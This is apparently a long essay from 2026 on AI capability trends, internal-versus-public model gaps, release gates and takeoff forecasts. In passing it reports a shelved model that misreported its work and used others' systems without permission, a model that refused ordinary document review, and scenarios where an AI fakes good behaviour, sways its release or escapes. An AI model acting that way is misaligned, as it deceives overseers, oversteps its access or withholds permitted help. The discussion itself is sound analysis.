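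*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman to limit how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before going past each limit, and the limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. The proposal doesn't set the threshold or explain how to pass the check.

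One measure it suggests is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also thought a limit on perplexity would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. A developer could then stay below the limit while its models became better at the long tasks that matter most for automating research.

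| Measure | Where it binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Critical threshold | Training, internal deployment and public release | Safeguards before work continues |
| OpenAI's alignment tests | Internal deployment and public release | Good enough behaviour, as OpenAI judges it |
| US executive order | Public release | Voluntary government access, up to 30 days before |
| Export controls on Anthropic | Public release, perhaps internal deployment | Withdrawal of two models for 19 days |
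| US request on GPT-5.6 | Public release | A limited release at first |
| SB 53 | Public release and internal deployment | Published risk assessments and a safety framework |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Public release | Published risk assessments |
| EU AI Act | Public release in the EU, with notice sometimes due during training | Evaluation, risk reduction and security |
| Amodei's proposal | Internal deployment, and training if the government blocks it | A wait of 60 to 90 days before AI research use |
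| Altman and Brockman's proposal | Training | Proven safeguards before each new limit |

### When gates produce jumps

A review that always takes the same time works like any other constant lag. If a developer that releases a model every three months has to add a 30-day review to every release, the first model under the new rule arrives four months after the previous one. After that, releases are again three months apart, and the public is a month further behind the developer.

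Pass-or-fail tests make public progress less even. Suppose a developer finishes a model every month, each one unit better than the last, and half of them fail at random. The public gets a release every two months on average, with an average gain of 2 units, so progress still averages one unit a month over several years. But one release in eight follows at least three failures in a row and is at least 4 units better than the previous release.

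Real failures are less random than this. If a model fails because it is too good at hacking, its successors will probably be even better at it, and all of them will fail until the safeguards improve. If that takes six months, the public gets nothing during that time and then at least 6 units at once. As with a skipped generation, AI Impacts' method would count this as a discontinuity only if the developer had sold slightly improved models in the meantime, because they would have flattened the trend.

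A jump of this kind requires the developer to keep improving its models while it waits. If tests or approval delay a release by six months, the progress builds up inside the company. Much less builds up when the six-month delay applies to training, so publicly available capabilities level off and don't fully catch up later. Some catch-up is still likely, because researchers can keep testing ideas on a small scale. OpenAI, for example, continued smaller training runs while it held back its largest one.

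Governments can also clear several companies' models at about the same time. In 2026, two models that the government had held back reached the public eight days apart. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July. The withdrawal of Fable 5 had also set the public frontier back slightly. Fable 5 had raised the best score on Epoch AI's index by 0.8 points, and the public lost that gain until the model returned, although what Anthropic could build had not changed.

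### Safety reasons and commercial reasons

OpenAI had commercial reasons to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra as well as safety ones. A bank doesn't want an agent that misreports its work and uses other people's systems without permission, so the model would have been a worse product for many customers. OpenAI probably also lost little by waiting, since it had released GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna that month and couldn't serve everyone who wanted its models. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the company had temporarily stopped new sign-ups for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much computing.

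The August pause is better evidence that safety concerns mattered. OpenAI had committed to the rule more than a year earlier, and the pause delayed its own research as well as its sales. The monitoring OpenAI added uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. OpenAI also risked falling behind Anthropic, which had insisted days earlier that its own safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). However, both companies were preparing to go public, and a serious accident could have ruined OpenAI's offering.

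OpenAI's safety framework also allows it to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. It may do so only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. A company can also rewrite its rules. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

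Government rules are harder for one company to rewrite, but companies can help shape them. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets rules that serve its own interests. The charge is plausible for outside testing and resident evaluators, which a company with Anthropic's revenue can afford more easily than a new competitor can. It is weaker for the 60-to-90-day wait, which applies to whoever has a much stronger model and gives everyone else time to catch up.

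Altman and Brockman's plan is harder to judge this way. OpenAI argues that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors, and shared limits would remove that risk. A company that sincerely wanted to slow down would ask for such limits, but so would a leading company that did not want to be overtaken while it dealt with its own safety problems.

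## Whether public measures of AI progress show jumps

If developers let progress build up while models wait for tests and approvals, charts of AI capability should show it. The most direct check is to plot the same models twice, once by public release date and once by date of first internal use, and compare the jumps. If the lag between the two dates were constant, the jumps would match. Smaller jumps on the release chart would mean that release decisions had made progress look smoother, and larger jumps would mean that they had made it look more abrupt.

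Nobody outside the companies can run this test properly yet, because it requires knowing when each model was first used internally. Epoch AI's index lists each model's release date and sometimes an earlier announcement date, but not the date of first internal use. Anthropic has published that date for Mythos Preview. Outsiders can therefore run the test only for a few models, one or two at a time.

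### Epoch's index

For its Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI gives each benchmark a difficulty and each model an ability, choosing the numbers that best reproduce the models' benchmark scores. It can then compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. A recent version used 59 benchmarks to score 264 models. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

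Since September 2024, the best public score has risen in a fairly straight line at 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without step-by-step reasoning. It departed most from that line at the start of the period. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's o1-mini beat the previous record by 6.6 points in September 2024, and o1 added 6.0 in December. No later record has added more than 3.2 points, which is about the uncertainty in a single score.

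By AI Impacts' measure, the September jump equaled about ten months of progress if the earlier trend was 6 points a year. The record had risen by only 3 points a year between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and at that rate the jump equaled about two years of progress. Both figures are far below the ten years that AI Impacts treats as interesting.

The change in slope has lasted longer than the jump, though its date is uncertain. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that progress on the index sped up by 90% in April 2024, before OpenAI had released a reasoning model. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of running comments begun in 2024, nostalgebraist (2024) later argued that the companies sped up at different times. In this account, OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic was slower to adopt large-scale training in reasoning. Separate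 doublings would explain why the industry's pace hasn't quadrupled. Anthropic's later adoption of this training is also an alternative to METR's explanation, which is that AI assistance caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration.

### Two partial tests

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. If we date models by their release, the record rose by 6.0 points with o1 in December, 2.0 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and 2.4 with o3 in April. If we date o3 by its announcement instead, the entire 10.4-point rise happens within four days in December, and Gemini 2.5 Pro never sets a record.

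This comparison probably overstates the smoothing. OpenAI may have improved o3 between the two dates, and Google may have been using Gemini 2.5 Pro internally well before March. Dating one company's model earlier without doing the same for its rivals' models tends to make that model's step look bigger.

Looking at one company avoids the problem with rivals. Anthropic's best public score rose by 1.0 point with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, 1.8 with Opus 4.8 in May and 4.8 with Fable 5 in June. But Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview since 24 February. If that model was about as good as Fable 5, the company's best internal score rose by as much as 7.5 points in one step, while customers received the same gain over three releases. The internal step would have been only 4.8 points if staff already had Opus 4.8 in February, and smaller still if the first version of Mythos Preview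 was weaker than the finished one.

So in both cases, the public steps were probably smaller than the internal ones. But two well-known models are a poor sample, since people are most likely to record the early dates of impressive models.

### Unreleased models on Anthropic's own index

Anthropic keeps its own version of the index. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's. To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits two straight lines to the scores over time and compares their slopes.

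The choice of index changes whether Mythos Preview looks like a jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay whose title refers to Mythos Preview, relied on Anthropic's index. On Epoch's, outside estimates put the same model on trend, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

Anthropic's system cards include scores from this index, but other documents have provided the most useful figures on unreleased models. METR's November report plotted several unreleased models. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) noticed that two of them had the same dates as public models and scored 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, which is about three weeks of progress at the recent rate of 29 points a year. The shared dates suggest that the chart did not date these models by first internal use either. dprkay also found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times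 as steep as before fitted the data quite well.

Models that score close together on an index can differ more on particular tests. Model 2, which Anthropic never planned to release, scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for the company's researchers, according to Mowshowitz. Mythos Preview scored 54.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%.

In December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reported scores for three newer internal models. The table uses the numbers that *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, took from the charts.

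| Month in 2026 | Best unreleased model shown | Best public Claude model shown | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | 175.8 | 174.6 (Fable 5.1) | 1.2 |
| September | 181.8 | 177.4 (Opus 5.5) | 4.4 |
| November | 186.3 | 179.4 (Fable 5.2) | 6.9 |

The internal scores rose by 6.0 and then 4.5 points, while the public scores rose by 2.8 and then 2.0. Anthropic's September internal model scored higher than Fable 5.2. If Anthropic released the November model next, the public score would rise by 6.9 points, compared with 4.7 from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. The August gap is less certain because Fable 5.1 came out around the end of August, and the gap would have been wider before its release.

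These are the best public figures on the gap between any company's internal and public models, because Kaplan confirmed that the strongest of the three models is the strongest one Anthropic uses internally. The gap of 6.9 points equals just under three months of progress at 29 points a year, or almost six months at half that rate, which is closer to the older pace. Either would be a substantial lead, though perhaps a smaller one than readers imagined when Mills's sources described "far more powerful" internal models.

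### Perplexity

To calculate perplexity, developers test a model on text it hasn't seen. If p is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next, then

loss = average of −ln(p), and perplexity = e^loss

A model that always assigned a probability of one half to the right answer would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2; lower is better for both. Developers can measure loss on the base model, before post-training, so it gives an early indication of progress.

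*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026), published in November, reports the loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain 2026) fits two lines to this series. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 is the largest departure from trend in any of the main series. It is three and a half to five years ahead of the old trend, extended from either GPT-4.5 or o3. But OpenAI reached it over several models, so no single release made a jump of that size.

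gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw is right, a backlog built up in the research itself, and releasing models sooner would not have smoothed it. Another possibility is that the measurement is at fault. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a worry by the researcher Toby Ord that the curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI's sample of code is small and that its models have changed how they divide text into tokens.

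Some of the biggest changes in ability also barely show up in pretraining loss, including the arrival of reasoning models, the largest jump on Epoch's index. GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, and o3's is 0.902, yet they score 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3, at 0.876, but scores only 137. Loss improved sharply in 2026, but capability scores haven't accelerated as sharply.

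Anthropic's losses were measured on different text, so only their trend is worth comparing with OpenAI's. Loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.02 a year. It then kept falling at about the same rate, to 0.237 for Fable 5.2. If we instead use the November internal model, which had a loss of 0.225, as the endpoint, the recent rate doubles to about 0.04 a year.

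Part of that doubling comes from mixing two kinds of date. An unreleased model has no release date, so it has to be plotted by when the developer tested or used it. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) labels OpenAI's series by "release or evaluation date" for this reason. Suppose a developer improves by one unit a month and releases every model two months after testing it. Its public models form a straight line, but an unreleased model plotted on its test date sits two units above that line, as if progress had just sped up. Cotra and Denain avoid this problem by leaving OpenAI's internal model out of their fit. For Anthropic, dating Mythos Preview from its first internal use in February lowers the recent rate from about 0.04 to 0.035 a year, so most of the acceleration remains.

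### Time horizons

METR's time horizon has more natural units because it is measured in human working time. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) puts Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours and 50 minutes. METR originally found that time horizons doubled every seven months, but according to *METR Time Horizons*, recent models fit a doubling time of about three and a half months.

At that rate, a model released four and a half months after Opus 4.5 should have reached about 11 or 12 hours. METR put Mythos Preview at "at least" 16 hours, which is a month or two ahead of the trend. Because 16 hours was near the upper limit of what METR's tasks could measure, the model could be much further ahead without the estimate showing it.

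People have tried to get past the ceiling by estimating time horizons from scores on Epoch's index. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such estimates with figures OpenAI and Google report for AI on their own research. At an 80% success rate, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some difference is unsurprising because real research is messier than benchmark tasks, but an apparent jump in an extrapolated time horizon is very weak evidence of a jump in what staff can delegate to AI.

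### How a test can jump when ability doesn't

ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test of interactive puzzles, seems to show a large jump. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in the paper *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1%, though people could solve every puzzle. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%.

A smooth improvement in ability can produce a result like this. Tests of the kind that make up Epoch's index often follow an S-shaped curve:

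score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

where a is how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. Suppose a is 0.5 and the difficulty is 165. A model with an ability of 155 scores 0.7%, and one with an ability of 167 scores 73%. At 14 points a year, that improvement would take about ten months. Someone who looked only at the test would see almost no progress for years and then a sudden success.

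The test setup also affects scores. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to the ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The setup alone therefore added almost 30 points. Anyone who compared the March scores with the 100% result would count those points as progress in the model.

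Tests that require a long chain of successes have even sharper thresholds. The UK AI Security Institute's "The Last Ones" is a simulated network attack with 32 steps. As *How good is Mythos?* explains, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, meaning that it finished all 32 steps in at least one of ten attempts. If each step has the same chance of success, one failure ends the attempt, and failures are independent, the results look like this:

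| Chance of success at each step | Completes one attempt | Completes at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 3% | 29% |
| 95% | 19% | 88% |
| 99% | 72% | Over 99.9% |

If a model's success rate at each step of a multi-step attack improves from 80% to 95%, the whole attack goes from almost certain failure to probable success. Real attackers can retry failed steps, so their overall success rises less steeply, but a pass-or-fail test still doesn't show progress below the pass mark.

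GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never succeeded on the institute's hardest network, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. The institute's December report says that the models worked unaided, with safeguards off and nobody defending the network. A setup error had also given them extra access at the start. Counting only full successes probably accounts for some of this jump, but OpenAI's base models were also improving unusually quickly. To separate the two effects, we would need to know how far Sol got before it failed.

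Even without a pass mark, the size of a jump depends on the scale. A rise in time horizon from 4 hours to 16 is 12 extra hours, or two doublings. A rise from 16 to 64 is also two doublings but adds 48 hours, so progress that is steady in doublings accelerates when measured in hours. Similarly, ten points on Epoch's index may not represent the same improvement at 130 as at 160. A jump is therefore more trustworthy if it appears on several different measures. Epoch AI found a faster trend on three of the four it tested, although benchmarks often share similar tasks, so their results are not fully independent evidence.

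### How often other technologies have jumped

AI Impacts' history of technology gives a rough idea of how surprising a large jump would be. Grace found century-sized jumps in about a third of the 37 trends. But AI Impacts chose many of the trends because people had suggested that they contained jumps, so a third is closer to an upper limit than to the chance of such a jump in a typical technology.

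The rate per year is much lower. On average, each trend had about one discontinuity worth ten or more years of progress per fifty years of data, and about one worth a century or more per thousand years. At those rates, a trend would have roughly an 8% chance of the smaller kind over four years and a 0.4% chance of the larger.

AI may well differ from that average, since it gets far more money and attention than most technologies in the sample did. Jumps in the sample were also measured against trends that were often slow. On Epoch's index, ten years of progress at the current rate would be 140 points, more than the gap between its weakest and strongest models, so a much smaller jump could still matter a great deal.

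### What bond prices say about surprise

Financial markets provide a measure that doesn't depend on benchmark scales. A model release should move prices only if investors learn something from it that they didn't expect. In standard economic theory, a higher chance of transformative AI should raise long-term real interest rates. People who expect AI to make them much richer or kill them have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them higher rates.

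Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied bond markets around major AI releases and found that yields on long-dated bonds consistently fell, as MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* describes. Investors seem to have concluded that AI would raise growth by less than they had thought, or that it was less likely to cause a catastrophe, but we can't tell which from the yields alone.

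The result is some evidence that public releases did not repeatedly surprise investors with how close transformative AI was. It is weaker evidence that the steps in capability were small, because a large advance may leave yields unchanged if investors have already heard about it, while a modest one can lower them if investors had hoped for more. If investors' expectations were right on average, good and bad surprises should roughly cancel out over many releases. A consistent fall in yields suggests either that investors repeatedly expected too much or that the study covered too few releases for the surprises to balance.

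The findings describe markets as of September 2025, before Mythos and GPT-6. A useful follow-up would compare how yields moved when companies released models and when they first revealed them. For example, if yields moved more when OpenAI announced its olympiad result than when it launched GPT-5.2, the release date would be the wrong day to look for surprise.

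## What a gap between internal and public models does to takeoff

If the best public model is always three months behind the best internal one, outsiders have only slightly weaker AI while progress is slow. The difference becomes much larger once AI speeds up AI research, because each month then brings more progress than the month before.

### A three-month lag in 2028 and 2029

*Model access for third-parties*, an essay from June 2026, estimates how much more they would lose. It compares people at the leading developer with outsiders such as independent safety researchers and auditors. Its figures are projections from a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the AI 2027 scenario. A speedup of 2.8 means research on AI software goes 2.8 times as fast as it would without AI.

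| Date | Insiders' speedup | Outsiders' speedup, 3-month lag | Insiders' advantage | Outsiders' speedup, 6-month lag | Insiders' advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 | About 2 | 1.4 times | About 1.5 | 1.9 times |
| February 2029 | 84 | 9 | 9 times | 3.3 | 25 times |
| May 2029 | 1,700 | 84 | 20 times | 9 | 190 times |

The outsiders' speedup is what insiders had three or six months earlier. If s(t) is the insiders' speedup at time t and L is the lag, the insiders' advantage is

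s(t) / s(t − L)

If the speedup doubles every d months and public models lag internal ones by a fixed L months, the insiders' advantage is 2^(L/d), which stays constant as long as d does. In the projection, d falls from about six months in spring 2028 to about three weeks a year later. A three-month lag therefore puts outsiders half a doubling behind at first and more than four doublings behind by May 2029. To keep the insiders' advantage at 1.4 then, the developer would have to cut its lag to about ten days, less than half the time METR had to test GPT-5.

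At the February 2029 speeds, insiders would do 21 years of ordinary research in three months, while outsiders with a three-month lag would do a little over two years of it.

The essay's author thinks the table probably overstates the gap, because many outsiders work on problems where AI helps less than it does with software. But the table's estimate also depends on outsiders eventually getting the same model and using it just as freely. Safeguards, high prices and usage limits could hold them back further, and a developer might never release its best model at all. The author considered that last possibility the most serious. They thought there was perhaps a 10% chance that Mythos-level models would be the last generation on general sale, but Anthropic and OpenAI have both sold stronger models since.

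### The forecasts of November 2026

The projection's dates are already outdated. Its first row fits the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), in which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" to mid-2028. A company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their forecasts had shortened only slightly.

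Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed progress substantially. A company would rather rely on such an AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The projection in the table had put that in February 2029.

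Lifland and colleagues' main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled. They calculated that AI alone accounted for a 1.7-fold acceleration. Even the most aggressive version of their August forecast had given this less than a 4% chance by November. They concluded that their model was wrong, but such an unlikely result is also a reason to doubt the measurement, which METR treated as uncertain.

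Simpler methods gave dates for the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. The full model gave a median of February 2027 when restricted to scenarios that matched METR's estimate. The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them used data from Anthropic.

The group's earlier record is mixed. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. They raised the estimate to 75% in July. By November, they thought AI's contribution to the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

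### Less warning for everyone else

The evidence that changed these forecasts came from inside Anthropic. Someone who saw only public models in August had much less reason to expect the change, and would have learned of it in November only because Anthropic let METR investigate and publish its findings. Outsiders can therefore get warning only from the models they can use and the information developers disclose. If the gap between internal and public models grows, they depend more on disclosure.

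A delay in disclosure, like a delay in release, takes away more warning time when progress is fast. In the projection, the time from automated coder to superintelligence is 11 months. If the public learned about the automated coder three months late, more than a quarter of that time would already be gone. AI Futures Notes points to a similar problem in AI 2027, where only the leading company and a few senior officials see the intelligence explosion. Public models are months behind, which contributes to a lack of effective action. The scenario illustrates the danger but isn't evidence that governments would have acted if they had known more.

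### Safety research outside the leading company

A large gap would leave independent safety researchers studying old models with old tools. *Model access for third-parties* argues that giving them the best internal models might be better than increasing their organisations' staff tenfold. With a three-month lag, this claim seems unlikely to hold in June 2028, when equal access would make them only 1.4 times as fast. It becomes plausible around February 2029, when they would be about nine times as fast with equal access.

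A commenter on the essay expected most good safety research to happen outside the leading company when it matters most, partly because many safety researchers work for companies that won't be in the lead. The leader might also restrict its best model to a small group of employees. Someone who joins a developer to work on safety could therefore still lack access to the best model.

A developer can give researchers access to a model without releasing it to everyone. In November 2026, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire began assessments inside OpenAI, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. This access should help them find out whether OpenAI's models and safeguards are safe. It wouldn't necessarily let them use the models to speed up their own projects, which is the benefit the projection measures.

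Public release doesn't guarantee useful access either. The essay's author expected safeguards to matter little, but several researchers replied that safeguards were already hindering their work. One said Apollo had no access to a version of Fable without its strict limits on AI research. Another, who does strategy research at Forethought, said Fable fairly often refused to help review documents and think through arguments.

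### Control of the strongest AI

A developer with a large private lead has abilities that governments, rivals and voters lack. AI Futures Notes warns that AI could take over on behalf of a small group, and also that it could pursue goals nobody chose. Wider release makes it harder for a small group to gain this much power, because many other people then have AI of similar ability.

But the developer still has more power than customers who get the same model. It keeps the weights, can cut off their access, and has far more computing power than almost any of them. OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 copies of its mathematics model on one problem, which few customers could afford. Release therefore does less to reduce the concentration of power when the scarce resource is chips rather than the model.

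### Misuse, defence and faster rivals

Public release also gives a model to people who want to do harm. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, describes a "defender's window", a brief period when AI can give cyber defenders an advantage that may not last. A limited release can create such a window, but the window helps only if defenders can use the time, and OpenAI notes that some of the security problems, such as insecure software and underfunded maintenance, have persisted for decades.

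AI Futures Notes expects delaying public release to reduce misuse in the short term. Over the next one to five years the effect is less clear, because public release also teaches people about the dangers and lets more of them prepare. The effect may also differ between fields. Defending against biological attacks is probably harder than defending against hacking, but a model can refuse dangerous biology requests without hindering many defenders, so refusals on a public model may achieve much of what a delay would in that field.

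Rivals benefit from release too, since they can use the new model in their own research or train on its answers. AI Futures Notes calls this plausibly the biggest disadvantage of public release, because it speeds up AI progress in general and shortens the leader's lead. A shorter lead gives the leader less time for safety work if it is cautious, or for getting further ahead if it is reckless.

Anthropic has tried to reduce this problem by limiting customers' use of Fable for frontier AI research. The limits also stop some safety researchers from using it, so slowing rivals this way can also slow the people who check the developer's work.

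### Whether to delay release

OpenAI's argument for gradual release depends on its view of how AI will develop. According to its *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI used to expect general AI to arrive in a sudden leap. On that view, developers could prepare only by treating existing systems as more dangerous than they seemed, as OpenAI did when it withheld GPT-2. OpenAI now thinks general AI will be one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. Under its policy of iterative deployment, it releases successive models in small steps so that it can learn from each one before building the next and society has time to adapt.

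Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, has moved towards this position. His company had planned to build superintelligence without first selling weaker systems, which would let it avoid the compromises that come with market competition. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said he still saw merit in the plan but now placed more importance on releasing AI incrementally and in advance. He said that people, including most AI researchers, find it very hard to imagine AI much more powerful than what they have used, and that reading an essay about it is no substitute for seeing it work.

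Sutskever predicted that developers would become "much more paranoid" about safety once AI felt powerful to them, and that governments and the public would also want to act. In November 2026, employees told Mills that their companies should stop training new models, which fits the prediction fairly well. Most people had not seen those models, so the public could not have reacted the same way.

Patel gave another reason to release AI gradually. Aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them, and he saw no reason AI would be different.

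The strongest objection to learning from release is that the next model may fail in new ways. OpenAI itself warns that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive". A large internal-public gap makes this worse, because by the time customers discover a problem, the developer may already be using a very different model to build its successor. Sutskever's argument has a separate problem, because impressive demonstrations alert rivals as well as the public. Google, for example, stopped holding back its chatbot soon after ChatGPT appeared.

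OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* says the company would significantly change its plans if the harms of release, such as helping malicious people or speeding up an unsafe race, began to outweigh the benefits. It might then restrict a model to trusted users or release only the model's output. The mathematics papers of October 2026 are an example of releasing only output. They showed the public a good deal about the unreleased model's ability but gave nobody a chance to find its faults.

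AI Futures Notes accepts much of the case for gradual release but objects to delaying only public release. An AI with harmful goals that does most of a company's research could give its successor those goals before any customer used either system. A test before public release would then come too late, because the successor might be able to fake good behaviour, influence the decision about its release or escape from the company. AI Futures Notes therefore recommends that anyone who delays public release also slow development and internal use.

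AI Futures Notes would go further for models that are close to automating AI research, and have companies release them to the public before using them for that research. The release lag would then be negative, at least for research use. The strongest objection is that the public would be using a model before its developer had learned much about how it behaves. AI Futures Notes acknowledges that internal use can help a developer judge whether a model is safe, but still prefers that such use start with less consequential work than AI research.

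Developers have begun to add safeguards at earlier stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes separate measures for research, internal deployment and public release. Models in research run in isolated computing environments, and staff test and closely monitor the models they use internally. Monitoring should make internal use safer, but it doesn't by itself slow the growth of the gap between internal and public models.

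The case for delaying release is strongest when a single misuse could kill a great many people, because developers then can't rely on learning from mistakes after release. The main objection is that other companies keep working while one waits. Open-weight models are only months behind the public frontier, so a developer that delays release for a year could lose most of the protection it wanted while its private lead kept growing. People would then have to deal with a larger jump in capabilities when it released the model.

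AI Futures Notes considers a strategy that might avoid some of these problems. Each developer would delay releasing its models just long enough to avoid advancing the public frontier, while giving defenders the best models available. This would take great discipline and cost the companies a lot of money. If one developer later abandoned the strategy and released its best model, society would be less prepared than if the public had seen each improvement along the way.

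At today's pace, outsiders lose little if a developer delays release by a month to test a dangerous model, so the case for testing first is strong. When AI is making research many times faster, they lose far more from a month's delay if the developer keeps using the model internally. Delaying internal use then becomes much more valuable than delaying public release alone.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky again

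Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about both what AI will be able to do and how it will affect the world. Release decisions mainly influence the effects.

| Prediction | Made by | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly worse AI comes before better AI | Christiano | Underlying capability |
| World output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one | Christiano | Underlying capability, release and adoption |
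| A small design change can push AI past a threshold | Yudkowsky | Underlying capability |
| AI improves itself faster than weaker systems can spread through the economy | Yudkowsky | Underlying capability, release and adoption |

In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky argued mostly about evidence on capability. When they discussed EfficientZero, a program that had reportedly learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames, Yudkowsky said the result, if true, seemed to falsify Christiano's view as applied to modern AI. In a conversation that included Cotra, Christiano suggested that Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump made by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and asked whether neural networks had noticeably changed the graph of chess-engine quality over time. Neither discussion depended on when a company chose to sell a product.

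METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace is newer evidence of the same kind, and it fits Christiano's view better than Yudkowsky's. AI seems to have made research considerably faster while still needing human researchers, so a moderately useful AI researcher has come before a fully automated one. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky's view, because his threshold could still lie ahead.

World output is a poor test of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano if developers hold models back. Suppose the projection is right and the release lag is six months. Customers would get the automated coder in December 2028, five months before superintelligence arrived inside the company. The economy would barely have time to respond, and the takeoff would look sudden to the public, as Yudkowsky expects. Yet inside the company, weaker AI would have come before stronger AI at every stage, as Christiano expects.

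A six-month release lag would take up a much smaller part of a longer takeoff, such as the one the researcher Tom Davidson forecast in 2023. As Scott Alexander describes it on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs to being able to do all of them, and superintelligence would follow within another year. But Davidson's percentages are about the jobs AI could do in principle, and companies would need more time to put it to work.

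Releases could also affect how fast capabilities improve. In Davidson's model, impressive demonstrations persuade investors to spend much more on AI, which pays for larger training runs. A developer that hid its best work might therefore slow its own progress, unless it could persuade investors in private.

Withholding models also weakens Christiano's description of slow takeoff as AI having a larger impact on the world, sooner. Yudkowsky called this wording disingenuous, because people who expected a slow takeoff usually expected AI's large effects to come later, measured from 2021. "Sooner" was right only relative to the arrival of superintelligence. If developers delay release but keep building, even that becomes less true, because the effects come later while superintelligence arrives on the original date.

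### When adoption is slower than release

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that human and organisational change, more than AI capability, will limit how quickly society changes. For example, even if AI found promising drugs much faster, patients would still have to wait years for clinical trials. They nonetheless expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and consider AI transformative. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor had compared AI with electricity and the internet, which were also transformative.

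If adoption is this slow, short release lags matter little to most of the economy. A hospital that takes five years to adopt a new tool will wait only 5% longer if the tool comes out three months late. Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they put less weight on restricting access and more on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm from AI.

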